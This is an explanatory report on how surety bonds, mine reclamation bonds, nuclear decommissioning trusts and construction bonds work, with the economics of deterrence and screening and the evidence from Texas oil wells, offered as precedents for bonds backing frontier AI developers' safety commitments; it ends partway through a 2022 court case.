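# Mine Reclamation, Nuclear Decommissioning and Construction Bonds as Precedents for AI Safety Bonds

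## What a bond is, and why one is suggested for AI developers

In construction and mining regulation, a bond is a guarantee. One party makes a promise to another, and if the first party breaks it, the second collects a stated sum or a guarantor gets the work done. Governments in the United States have required bonds from building contractors since the nineteenth century and from strip miners since 1939, and they make nuclear operators set money aside for dismantling their reactors. An AI safety bond would apply the same device to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would put up a sum, or find a guarantor for it, and would lose the money if it broke a safety commitment it had stated in advance.

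The idea responds to a weakness in AI developers' current safety commitments, which the developers write themselves and can usually rewrite. Most developers publish these commitments in a safety framework, a document that sets out the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all of them provided for their own revision. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document." Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly since September 2023, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and in the process dropped a pledge to pause development, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

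Developers have respectable reasons to keep these frameworks loose. The science of testing models changes quickly, and a company that stops alone may just let a rival take the lead. But a regulator or customer reading a framework can't easily tell which commitments the developer would keep once they became expensive, which is why there is interest in backing them with money.

### Three parties and a sum

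Suppose a town hires a contractor to build a footbridge for $200,000. Before work starts, the town requires a bond, in which a third company, usually an insurer, guarantees the contractor's promise to build the bridge. The company is called the surety, the contractor is the principal, and the town is the obligee, who can claim on the bond if the contractor breaks the promise. The surety charges the contractor, say, $4,000 and has it sign an agreement to repay anything the surety has to pay out. The most the town can collect under the bond, called the penal sum, is $200,000.

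The contractor runs out of money after the town has paid it $120,000. The town still holds the other $80,000 of the price, but the cheapest firm willing to finish the bridge wants $130,000. The town declares a default and claims the missing $50,000 from the surety. Mining regulators use the term "forfeiture" for this step, in which the obligee collects on the bond after a default. The surety pays, then seeks repayment from the contractor. If it recovers $30,000, it has lost $20,000 on a job that earned it $4,000.

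If the second firm had asked for $300,000, the gap would have been $220,000. The town would have had to pay the last $20,000 itself, because it can't claim more than the penal sum. A bond may therefore not cover the full loss if the estimate used to set the penal sum is too low.

Insurers write most of these bonds, but a bond differs from insurance in who bears the loss. An insurer collects premiums from many customers, expects some of them to have accidents, and does not ask those customers to repay their claims. A surety expects the contractor to finish the job. If the contractor fails, the surety covers the loss and then bills the contractor, much as a parent who co-signs a loan would expect the child to repay them. The contractor pays for the bond, but the bond protects the town that hired it. Liability insurance would shift part of the cost of an AI developer's failure onto the insurer,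 while a developer with a surety bond would still bear the whole cost if it was solvent.

A fine also takes money from a company that breaks a rule, but the government has to collect it afterward, when a bankrupt mining company may have nothing left to pay. With a bond, the cash or the guarantor is in place before the work begins. The obligee still has to declare a default and, if the surety contests it, prove that the company broke its promise.

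Surety bonds differ from the bonds that investors trade, which are loans. A company that sells $10 million of debt bonds has $10 million more to spend and pays interest on it. A company that posts a $10 million surety bond receives no money, pays a premium every year, and may have to pledge some of its assets.

### Other ways to stand behind a promise

Regulators often accept alternatives to a surety bond, and they call all of these arrangements financial assurance. The simplest alternative is for the company to deposit cash with the regulator, or hand over another asset as collateral, which the regulator can take if the company breaks its promise. With a letter of credit, a bank agrees to pay the regulator on demand and then recovers the money from the company. This is close to cash for the regulator, while the company keeps its cash but uses up some of its capacity to borrow.

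A trust fund is money that a trustee holds apart from the company's own assets, so the company cannot spend it on other things. The company can pay into the fund gradually, which suits a very large bill that is decades away. But the company may fail, or close its plant early, before it has paid in the full amount.

A self-bond is the company's own promise to pay, with no third party or collateral behind it. The regulator accepts it after judging from the company's accounts that the company is financially sound. A self-bond costs the company almost nothing, but it is unreliable when the company is in financial trouble, which is when the regulator needs it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that state and federal agencies held about $10.2 billion in surety bonds, collateral and self-bonds for coal mines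 in 2017. Of the energy and mining sectors whose federal rules GAO had reviewed, only coal allowed self-bonding. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending the practice, after three of the largest American coal companies had filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

These forms differ in whose solvency the regulator depends on. With cash, it depends on nobody's. With a letter of credit it depends on a bank's, with a surety bond on an insurer's, and with a self-bond on that of the company that made the promise.

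### The three older regimes

In construction, the contractor promises the project's owner to complete defined work for an agreed price. The owner may be a private company, but bonding is most firmly established in public works, where the obligee is a government. The promise comes due within the months or few years of the job, and a default is easy to see because the building is visibly unfinished. Most contractors finish, so most of these bonds expire without a claim.

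A coal mine operator's obligation lasts longer. The operator must reclaim the land, which generally means refilling and regrading it to roughly its original shape and restoring vegetation. The obligee is a state regulator or, where a state does not run its own program, a federal office. Some of the work can be done while the mine is producing, but much of the cost comes near the end, when coal and revenue are running out. After planting, the operator has to show that the vegetation has taken hold, for a period of five years in wetter places and ten in drier ones, according to GAO.

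The wait is longest in nuclear power. A reactor's owner promises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the reactor, to dismantle the plant and clean up the site. A reactor may run for forty years or more, and the rules allow up to sixty years after shutdown to finish the job. Because the plant stops selling electricity at shutdown, American operators rely mainly on a decommissioning trust, which they pay into while the plant runs and leave to grow.

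A mine or a reactor will certainly need cleaning up, and the only doubt is who will pay, whereas a footbridge contractor's bond covers something that might go wrong.

### How mining came to need bonds

Before miners had to back a promise to restore land with money, the law did little to make them restore it. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, an article in the *California Law Review*, traces this history to the nineteenth-century American West, where a landowner could sue a mine for fouling the water but nobody had a general duty to restore mined land. An 1861 Colorado statute told miners to keep their waste on their own property or pay for the damage. This helped neighbors who could prove a loss, but it didn't require miners to repair damage to their own land.

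A few landowners tried to use contracts to make mining companies restore the land. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.*, a 1962 case, an Oklahoma couple had leased half their farm to a coal company on detailed restoration terms. The company mined the land and did not restore it. A jury awarded the couple $5,000 for the cleanup, but the state supreme court cut the award to $300, the amount by which the damage had lowered the farm's market price. The company therefore paid far less in damages than the restoration would have cost.

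West Virginia had by then taken a different route. Strip mining, which removes the soil and rock above a seam instead of tunneling to it, was leaving whole counties with nearly worthless land and a shrinking property tax base. In 1939 the state passed what *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* identifies as the first environmental repair statute. Operators had to replace the rock and soil they had removed and take steps to prevent flooding, stagnant water and stream pollution. They also had to post cash or a surety bond for each acre they mined, which they forfeited if they did not do the work. The state no longer had to show that anyone had suffered a loss, only that land had not been reclaimed.

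By the late 1960s nearly every state with substantial surface mining had a law of this type, though many were weak, shaped by the industry and poorly enforced. In 1977 Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act (SMCRA), which let states choose between running a program that met federal minimum standards and having a new federal office regulate their mines directly. Under SMCRA an operator must get a permit before mining, file a reclamation plan, and provide enough financial assurance for the regulator to complete the reclamation if the operator abandons the site. The act also lets states accept self-bonds from operators that meet certain conditions.

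The article distinguishes these duties from ordinary liability for pollution. A company is liable for pollution only if it contaminates something, so it can avoid the cost by taking care. A mine operator must pay for reclamation however carefully it digs, and an engineer can estimate the cost from the plan. An AI developer that keeps its safety commitments has no comparable cleanup to pay for. If it breaks one, for instance by skipping a test, the result may be no damage or a catastrophe, and no engineer can estimate the cost of repair. Mining bonds are therefore a useful model for how to hold the money and when to return it, but much less useful for deciding how much to require.

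### What the developers have promised

Most of the commitments that an AI safety bond would secure are in developers' safety frameworks. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks focus on a model's ability to help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its skill at cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behavior. A typical framework describes how the company will test for these abilities, how it will guard the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and who in the company decides whether to release the model. The same report says that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, with no standardized external audits.

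The core of most frameworks is a set of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. His main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. Actual frameworks are less complete than this example.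 In December 2025, METR compared twelve and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

These documents were voluntary at first but now have some legal force in California. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a 2025 state law known as SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The developer still chooses what to promise in the framework, and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section does not require the developer to put up any money in advance, and the legislature cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer,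 Ziosi and colleagues (2026) approve of this arrangement, in which companies design their own safeguards, because they hold most of the expertise, and the government can check their claims.

Other states have followed. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois has gone further by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counts dozens of AI bills introduced in Congress by September 2026.

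California may soon stop leaving AI companies to write their own safety standards. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down, as summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but if they become law, frontier developers will be closer to the position of a coal operator, who cannot amend the state's reclamation standards when the work gets expensive.

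## How a bond changes what a company does

A company that has posted a bond may still break its promise if the breach saves more than it is likely to cost. Suppose a mining company has promised to line a waste pond to keep acidic water out of a nearby stream. Leaving out the liner would save it $2 million. The pond will soon be full and an inspector may never notice, so the company estimates a 40 percent chance that the regulator will discover and prove the breach, in which case it would lose a $10 million bond. The expected loss is $4 million, which is more than the saving, so a company that cares only about money will install the liner.

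Put generally, the company keeps its promise when

p × B > S

where p is the chance that the regulator proves a breach, B is the sum the company would then lose, and S is what the breach saves.

Often the company loses less than the full bond. A surety might pay the regulator $10 million and then recover only half of that from the company because it is nearly bankrupt. If c is the share of the bond that the company itself pays, the condition becomes p × c × B > S, so the bond must exceed S ÷ (p × c). With half the bond recovered, the mining company's expected loss falls to $2 million, the same amount it saves by cheating, so the bond no longer gives it a reason to install the liner.

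| Chance that the regulator proves the breach | Share the company loses | Bond needed to outweigh a $2 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | more than $2.5 million |
| 40% | 100% | more than $5 million |
| 40% | 50% | more than $10 million |
| 10% | 50% | more than $40 million |

Better inspection can therefore have the same effect as a bigger bond, and so can faster collection. If the regulator takes ten years to collect the full $10 million, and the company can earn 8 percent a year on its money in the meantime, that loss is equivalent to about $4.6 million today. Multiplied by 40 percent, this is less than the $2 million saving.

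Fines, lawsuits and lost permits also give the company a reason to install the liner. If it already expects to lose more than $2 million to them if it skips the liner, it will install the liner without a bond. A bond changes the decision when the other penalties are too small, or when the company might have no money left to pay them.

Keeping the $10 million bond in place also costs the company $200,000 a year, at a premium of 2 percent. The company pays this whether or not it installs the liner, so the premium doesn't affect that choice, but it does affect whether the company opens the mine. A mine that would earn $1.5 million over ten years, after paying for the liner, would lose money after $2 million in premiums.

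The premium is usually too small to push companies to finish their work early and get the bond back. Without a firm deadline, a company does better to wait. If it puts off $10 million of reclamation for a year, it can earn $800,000 on the money at 8 percent, while keeping the bond costs it $200,000.

### Deterrence, screening and money for repair

A bond can deter a breach, screen out weak companies, and leave the obligee with money for repairs. It may do one of these well and another badly.

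In the footbridge example, the bond gave the town the full $50,000 it needed for repairs. The contractor repaid only $30,000 of that, and would have lost nothing if it had been penniless. Deterrence depends on how much the company loses, which under a surety bond can differ greatly from what the obligee receives. With a cash deposit, the two amounts are the same. A self-bond from a bankrupt company may provide neither deterrence nor money for repairs.

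A bond requirement screens companies before any work begins. A company that can't pay the premium, or can't find a surety willing to guarantee it, doesn't get the permit. A surety that expects to lose money on a company will refuse it or ask for collateral, so the regulator gets a second opinion on the company's finances. The requirement also keeps out some honest, competent companies that are short of cash.

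Other policies can produce one of these effects alone. If a state charges every mine the same fee per ton for a cleanup fund, it will have money for repairs, but a careless operator will pay no more than a careful one.

### Losing the whole bond or paying for the work

Construction and reclamation bonds usually pay the cost of finishing the job, up to the penal sum, while other bonds pay the whole sum on breach, whatever the loss. This difference greatly affects how strongly a bond deters breach.

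Suppose the mining company's bond covers only the cost of completion, and the regulator can hire someone to install the missing liner for $2.5 million. Leaving out the liner saves the company $2 million and carries a 40 percent chance of losing $2.5 million, or $1 million on average, so the company will leave it out. Raising the penal sum from $10 million to $100 million would not change this, because the claim would still be $2.5 million.

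A completion bond deters only when the regulator is very likely to prove the breach, or when finishing the work costs the regulator far more than it would have cost the company. The older regimes mostly meet the first condition, since anyone can see a half-built bridge or an open pit. An AI developer that skips a safety test leaves no such evidence. Running the test late might cost little, and it might not undo the harm if the developer has already released the model. A completion bond would therefore give the developer almost no reason to run the test on time, so an AI safety bond would have to make the developer forfeit a sum fixed in advance.

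Full forfeiture also has drawbacks. If a late report and a concealed disaster both cost $10 million, a company that has already missed the reporting deadline would lose no more of its bond by concealing a disaster. A regulator may also hesitate to take $10 million over a late report, and if companies expect that hesitation, p falls. Smaller forfeitures for smaller breaches would avoid both problems, but someone would have to decide how serious each breach is.

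Courts add a further obstacle when the bond is a private contract. In early modern England, a borrower of £100 might sign a bond for £200 that became void if he repaid on time. If he paid late, he owed the full £200. Courts of equity began to relieve such borrowers, and around 1700 Parliament limited lenders to recovering what they had actually lost. This is why the "penal sum" of a modern bond is normally a ceiling on what can be recovered for actual losses.

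American courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties, but two parties may agree in advance on the damages for a breach if the figure is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard the loss would be to prove. Similarly, under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a court will not enforce a penalty in a bond to the extent that it exceeds the loss. English courts have been more lenient since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi*. They now consider whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

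Suppose a hospital chain buys access to an AI model under a contract in which the developer forfeits $50 million if it skips a promised test. The developer skips the test and nothing goes wrong. In an American court, the developer could argue that the hospital chain lost nothing and that the $50 million is a penalty. The hospital chain could answer that courts give parties the most latitude to set damages in advance when losses are very hard to prove, as they are with an untested model. But it would have to show that the $50 million was based on an estimate of the loss.

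A legislature can avoid most of this dispute by writing the forfeiture into a statute, which the court then has to interpret. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a state law required a railroad to put up $100,000 as security for finishing a line through Rhode Island by a set date. The railroad did not finish, and the US Supreme Court let the state take the whole sum without proving a loss. But if a statute just calls for "a bond", a court may read it as securing only the actual cost of the work. A forfeiture meant as punishment also has to satisfy the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines.

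### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The economic case for requiring bonds starts from the fact that a court cannot take more than a defendant owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a person with $30,000 therefore treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. Such a person takes too little care and engages in activities that are not worth their risk. In one of his examples, a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only the $100 million.

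Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses an example to show how much a company needs to have at stake. Reading its figures in millions of dollars, an accident would do $100 million of harm, and spending $2.49 million on precautions lowers its probability from 15 to 10 percent. The precautions are worth buying because they prevent $5 million of expected harm. But if a company liable for any accident has only $20 million, they reduce its expected losses by just 5 percent of that, or $1 million. The company needs about $50 million at stake before the precautions save it more than they cost.

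The threshold is lower if the company pays only when it was careless. Taking the precautions then frees it from liability, so it avoids the full 15 percent chance of losing what it has. On the same figures, $16.6 million at stake is enough. This follows from a result in Shavell's earlier article that under a negligence rule, a company may take proper care even when it could not pay for the whole accident. A bond that a company forfeits for breaking a stated rule works similarly, so it can be much smaller than the disaster the rule is meant to prevent. But the rule has to describe the right precautions, and the regulator has to be able to tell whether the company followed it.

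In 2005, Shavell compared requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets with requiring them to buy insurance. A minimum-asset rule keeps out the companies with the least to lose, but some of those would have done more good than harm. He therefore found that the best minimum is less than the full harm a company could cause. If that harm is $100 million, a company with slightly less than $100 million at stake behaves almost as well as one with the full amount, so letting it operate does little extra harm, while keeping it out may lose something valuable.

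Compulsory insurance lets poorer companies operate, because they only have to afford the premium. Without insurance, a company with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If it must carry $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, which is closer to the average harm of $10,000. The company also has more reason to be careful if the insurer can see how careful it is and charges accordingly. If the insurer can't see this, insurance makes the company less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident.

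A surety bond works like an asset requirement while the company is solvent. Once the company is insolvent, the bond works like insurance, and only the surety's own checks can still put pressure on the company.

### Bonds for harm without a precedent

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, proposed bonds for technologies that have never been used and so have no damage record. The authority would set the bond by adding two sums. For the familiar parts of an activity, it would use the expected damage, calculated from experience. For the parts without precedent, it would use the worst outcome that people find believable, even though they cannot give it a probability. Perrings noted that a nuclear meltdown became more believable after Chernobyl, whether or not its probability had changed.

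The authority would revise the sum as evidence came in, which would give the company a reason to do research. In Perrings's model, the bond costs the company the interest it could have earned on the money. At 5 percent, a study that persuaded the authority to cut a bond from $100 million to $60 million would save the company $2 million a year. The company would keep paying for research until another dollar of it saved less than a dollar of interest. It would also delay the new activity until the bond had fallen enough for the activity to be profitable. The authority would earn interest on the bond and could fund its own research. It would need to do so because, as Perrings warned, company-funded research tends to understate the damage.

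Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, turned this into a more concrete scheme. A company would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do, and would get it back, with part of the interest, only by proving that the damage had not happened or would not happen. This would shift the burden of proof to the company from the injured public, who must prove harm under ordinary liability. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) presented the bond as a way to enforce the principle that polluters should pay, which had been hard to apply because of difficulties over how much they should pay and when.

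Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, made a similar case for bonds in nanotechnology, whose benefits and dangers were very uncertain. A ban would give up the benefits, and a cost-benefit analysis would need numbers that nobody had. A bond would let companies go ahead while making them pay if they were wrong.

Frontier AI looks like the kind of unprecedented activity these economists had in mind, but their rule for setting the amount is hard to apply here. If the worst plausible outcome is a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, the largest potential damage exceeds what any company could deposit or any surety would guarantee. The deterrence condition gives a smaller figure because it is based on what a developer saves by breaking a commitment. A bond of that size could discourage the breach, but it would cover only a small fraction of the pandemic's damage.

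*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on research into bonds that workers might post against shirking, and identifies moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions as the main limits. Moral hazard can affect the party that holds the bond as well as the party that posts it. An employer who keeps a forfeited bond has a reason to accuse an honest worker, and a regulator whose budget receives forfeited money would have a similar reason to accuse a company. Sending the money to a separate fund and letting a neutral body decide whether a breach occurred would reduce this temptation.

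A company with a good project may not have spare cash for a bond. Employers get around the same problem with workers by holding back pay until later in their careers, and Shogren and colleagues considered whether this had an environmental counterpart. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* proposes a similar arrangement, an "environmental earnout," in which the regulator would hold back part of an operator's profits until the operator had repaired the land. The operator would not need a large deposit at the start, but the regulator would hold almost no money if the project failed early.

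Kysar cites David Gerard's *The Law and Economics of Reclamation Bonds* (2000) among the works that analyze bonds as a way to get companies to comply with regulation. The economist James Boyd reviewed American financial assurance rules and concluded that they significantly improved deterrence, enforcement and the recovery of cleanup costs, although the rules needed improvement.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

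The best evidence on how companies respond to a bond comes from Texas oil and gas. Operators there must plug a well with cement when they finish with it, so that oil, gas and salty water don't leak into groundwater. Many small operators went out of business first and left "orphan" wells for the state to plug. In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every operator to post financial assurance, replacing a partial requirement from 1991.

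Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction to measure its effects. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month the state had assigned. During that year, Boomhower could compare operators that had posted bonds with otherwise similar ones that had not yet done so, without worrying that careful companies had chosen to go first.

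Many small companies left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that the annual exit rate rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10 percent. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28 percent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17 percent the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent. The smallest operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year, so even a modest premium could put them out of business.

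Small operators that stayed produced less, with output falling by about 5 percent among the smallest 80 percent of firms. Boomhower found no measurable drop when firms renewed their licenses in earlier or later years. Small firms also sold wells, often just before their bond was due. Among the smallest 60 percent of firms, about 16 percent of leases changed hands that year, compared with a normal 9 percent. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

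After the rule, companies leaving the industry orphaned about 3 wells a month in total, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly 23 percent per lease. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

The evidence is stronger for the effects on exit and production than for those on violations and blowouts. The results for exit and production come from the staggered renewals, but those for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after June 2001, and other things could have changed over that time. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change in its bond rules. In that comparison, the effect on exit was slightly larger, at 7.5 percentage points, and the fall in blowouts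 was smaller, at 51 percent. A large effect on accidents is therefore likely, although its exact size is uncertain.

Screening seems to explain much of the improvement. Insurers set premiums partly by an operator's safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, which had little reason to react to the bond. A bill analysis by the Texas House Research Organization noted that an operator with 100 wells had to file the same $250,000 bond as one with five or ten times as many. That is at most $2,500 a well, while plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Large companies that plugged their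 wells did so for other reasons, such as having assets that the state could pursue.

This limits what we can learn from Texas about AI developers. Texas had thousands of operators, many of them too poor to pay for the damage they might do, and the bond pushed out some of the worst. There are only a few frontier developers, and the largest can afford the premium on almost any bond a regulator is likely to require. A bond would have to influence them through deterrence, and the Texas bond was too small to test whether that works on large companies.

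Later research shows that a company can escape a weak bonding rule without going out of business, by selling its wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed sales of wells between companies in a 2026 working paper, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. The data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Wells that earn little are the most likely to be sold, and they tend to go to companies with lower revenue. After the sale, they produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. By contrast, when Texas introduced its bond, wells moved from weak companies to strong ones.

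A regulator can respond by keeping the seller's bond until the buyer has posted its own. That protects the public only if the buyer's bond is large enough to pay for plugging the wells. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states published by the research institute Resources for the Future, found that the bonds required in 11 of them would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

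## Construction bonds, where the guarantor vets the company and finishes the job

Construction sureties screen companies in more depth than the insurers behind the Texas oil bonds did, and when a contractor fails, they often have to get the building finished. Construction supplies about two-thirds of American sureties' premiums, according to Giuffrida and Rovigatti's *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (2018). Congress began requiring bonds on federal projects with the Heard Act in 1894, and replaced it in 1935 with the Miller Act, which still applies. The states have their own versions, called "Little Miller Acts."

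### From the bid to the contract

Suppose a contractor bids $10 million to build a laboratory for a federal agency. The contractor must send a guarantee with its bid, usually a bid bond, in case it wins and then refuses to sign the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, sets this guarantee at no less than 20 percent of the bid, up to $3 million, so here it would be at least $2 million.

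If the contractor wins, it must supply two more bonds. The performance bond guarantees that the contractor will build the laboratory, and the payment bond guarantees that it will pay its subcontractors and suppliers. On a private project, an unpaid subcontractor can usually place a lien on the property, a legal claim that may force its sale. Public buildings are generally immune from liens, so subcontractors rely on the payment bond instead.

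The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-2 Amount required* applies both bonds to construction contracts above $150,000 and normally sets each at 100 percent of the contract price. If the agency adds $1 million of work, each bond must increase by $1 million. The agency can accept a smaller performance bond if it judges that amount adequate.

The winning bid sets this penal sum, so nobody has to estimate the cost of a default. The sum is also generous. If the contractor fails halfway through, the agency still holds the unpaid half of the price, so its loss would exceed the $10 million bond only if finishing the laboratory cost more than $15 million.

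The $150,000 threshold has changed only once, in 2010, when it rose from $100,000, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Congress has since exempted it from the inflation adjustment that raises other purchasing thresholds every five years, and the October 2025 adjustment (Federal Register, 2025) did not change it. As prices rise, the bonding requirement therefore covers smaller and smaller jobs. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears contractors' disputes with the military, has held that the bonding clause is part of a federal construction contract even when the agency leaves it out.

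### What the surety checks, and what it can recover

Before it issues a bond, the surety reviews the contractor's finances, experience, management, profitability and other current jobs. It checks the other jobs because a contractor can fail by taking on too much work, even if each job would have been profitable. The Baldwin Group's *2026 Surety and SDI mid-year state of the market* (2026), a broker's report, suggests that overconfident expansion may now threaten sureties more than an economic downturn does.

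A government agency comparing sealed bids sees little of this. It mainly sees prices, and the lowest may come from a firm that has misjudged the job or plans to ask for more money later. The surety's premium corrects for some of that, because contractors add it to their bids. A risky firm pays a higher premium, so it has to bid higher than an equally efficient safe one and is less likely to win. Giuffrida and Rovigatti put the premium at mostly 0.5 to 3 percent of the contract price, or $50,000 to $300,000 for the laboratory. After the award, the surety has a legal right to information about progress and payments, which lets it spot trouble early.

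Asking for a bond of only half the contract price rarely saves an owner money, according to a legal digest for transit agencies from the National Academies Press. Sureties assess the risk of the whole contract and charge for it, whatever the penal sum.

The surety usually takes no collateral at the start. It relies on an indemnity agreement, in which the contractor promises to repay the surety and cover its legal and investigation costs. The agreement commonly lets the surety settle a claim in good faith and bill the contractor, and demand collateral once a claim looks likely. At smaller firms, the owners and sometimes their spouses sign too.

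Those personal signatures reduce the problem Shavell described, of companies ignoring losses beyond their assets. An owner who has signed personally still owes the debt if the company fails, and may lose savings or a house. Large companies with many shareholders generally give only a corporate indemnity, which leaves the shareholders' other assets out of reach.

Screening can also keep out competent firms. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), an article in the *American University Law Review*, describes a widespread belief that bonding requirements unnecessarily limit participation by women- and minority-owned businesses. The Federal Transit Administration, which funds local transit projects, discourages "unnecessary bonding" because it raises costs and reduces competition.

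### When the contractor fails

The steps after a default depend on the wording of the bond. Many American owners use the American Institute of Architects' *Document A312* (2010), a standard form that sets out these steps in detail. Suppose a county uses it for a $10 million library. The county has paid the contractor $6 million when work nearly stops and subcontractors begin to complain that they haven't been paid.

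The county first notifies the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default. Either the county or the surety can call for a meeting, which normally takes place within ten business days of the surety receiving the notice. At the meeting, the three parties may agree to give the contractor more time. If they don't, the county declares a default, terminates the contract and tells the surety. The surety doesn't have to act until the county has done all this and has also agreed to put the unpaid $4 million toward finishing the library.

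The surety investigates by going through the contract and payment records, inspecting the site and estimating the cost of the remaining work. It also checks whether the county broke the contract first. Suppose it concludes that finishing the library will cost $5.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than the county has left. It can then choose among several responses:

- **Finance the original contractor.** This makes sense if the contractor is competent and has merely run out of cash. The surety may advance it money or pay its subcontractors directly, as the law firm Williams Kastner explains. Under the A312 form, the county has to consent.
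- **Take over the work.** The surety hires a firm to finish the library and manages the job itself. The form caps the surety's liability at the penal sum under the other options, but not under this one. If the new firm finds that the foundations need replacing, the surety may end up paying more than $10 million.
- **Tender a replacement.** The surety finds a new contractor that the county accepts. The county signs a contract with it for $5.5 million, and the surety pays the $1.5 million difference. The new contractor supplies its own bonds.
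- **Pay the county.** The surety works out what it owes, pays it, and leaves the county to finish the library.

The surety can also deny the claim. Bruner and O'Connor point out in their treatise on construction law that a surety that does nothing gives up control over the cost of completion. The county hires whichever contractor it likes and then sues the surety for the excess cost.

Federal agencies use a shorter bond and take much of their procedure from the purchasing rules. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.404 Surety-takeover agreements*, the contracting officer must carefully consider the surety's proposals for finishing the job. The officer should normally accept an offer to complete unless the proposed firm is unqualified or the offer is against the government's interest. If the surety doesn't arrange completion, the officer awards a new contract under the regulation's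 *49.405 Completion by another contractor*, normally on the same plans and specifications, at the lowest price available.

In each case the surety has a reason to keep costs down, because it may not recover all its money under the indemnity agreement. It would like the cheapest acceptable contractor rather than the best available one, which the county would prefer, so the form gives the county a say over a replacement.

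### Defenses and delay

A surety owes the project's owner no more than the contractor did, so it can use the contractor's defenses. If the owner wrongly withheld payments, the contractor may have been entitled to stop work, in which case the surety would owe nothing. Overpaying the contractor can also cause trouble, because the surety was counting on the unpaid balance to fund completion.

The surety can also defend itself by showing that the owner didn't follow the required procedure. The law firm Bovis Kyle counts eight conditions that the A312 form imposes on the owner and finds that most courts enforce them. A 2024 ruling by the New York Appellate Division likewise treated the notice and termination steps as generally necessary before an owner can sue. The 2010 edition of the form relaxes the rule on the first notice, so that skipping it releases the surety only to the extent that the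 surety can show harm. This exception doesn't cover an owner who never terminates the contract.

That omission was costly in the First Circuit's *Arch Insurance Company v. The Graphic Builders LLC* (2022). Graphic, the general contractor on an apartment project in Boston's Charlestown neighborhood, had hired RCM Modular to make and assemble a four-story building for about $8.6 million. Arch guaranteed RCM's work to Graphic on the A312 form. Soon after RCM delivered the units in May 2018, Graphic complained that the windows leaked and the exteriors were misaligned. RCM tried and failed to fix the windows, and the window manufacturer refused to provide the warranty RCM had promised.

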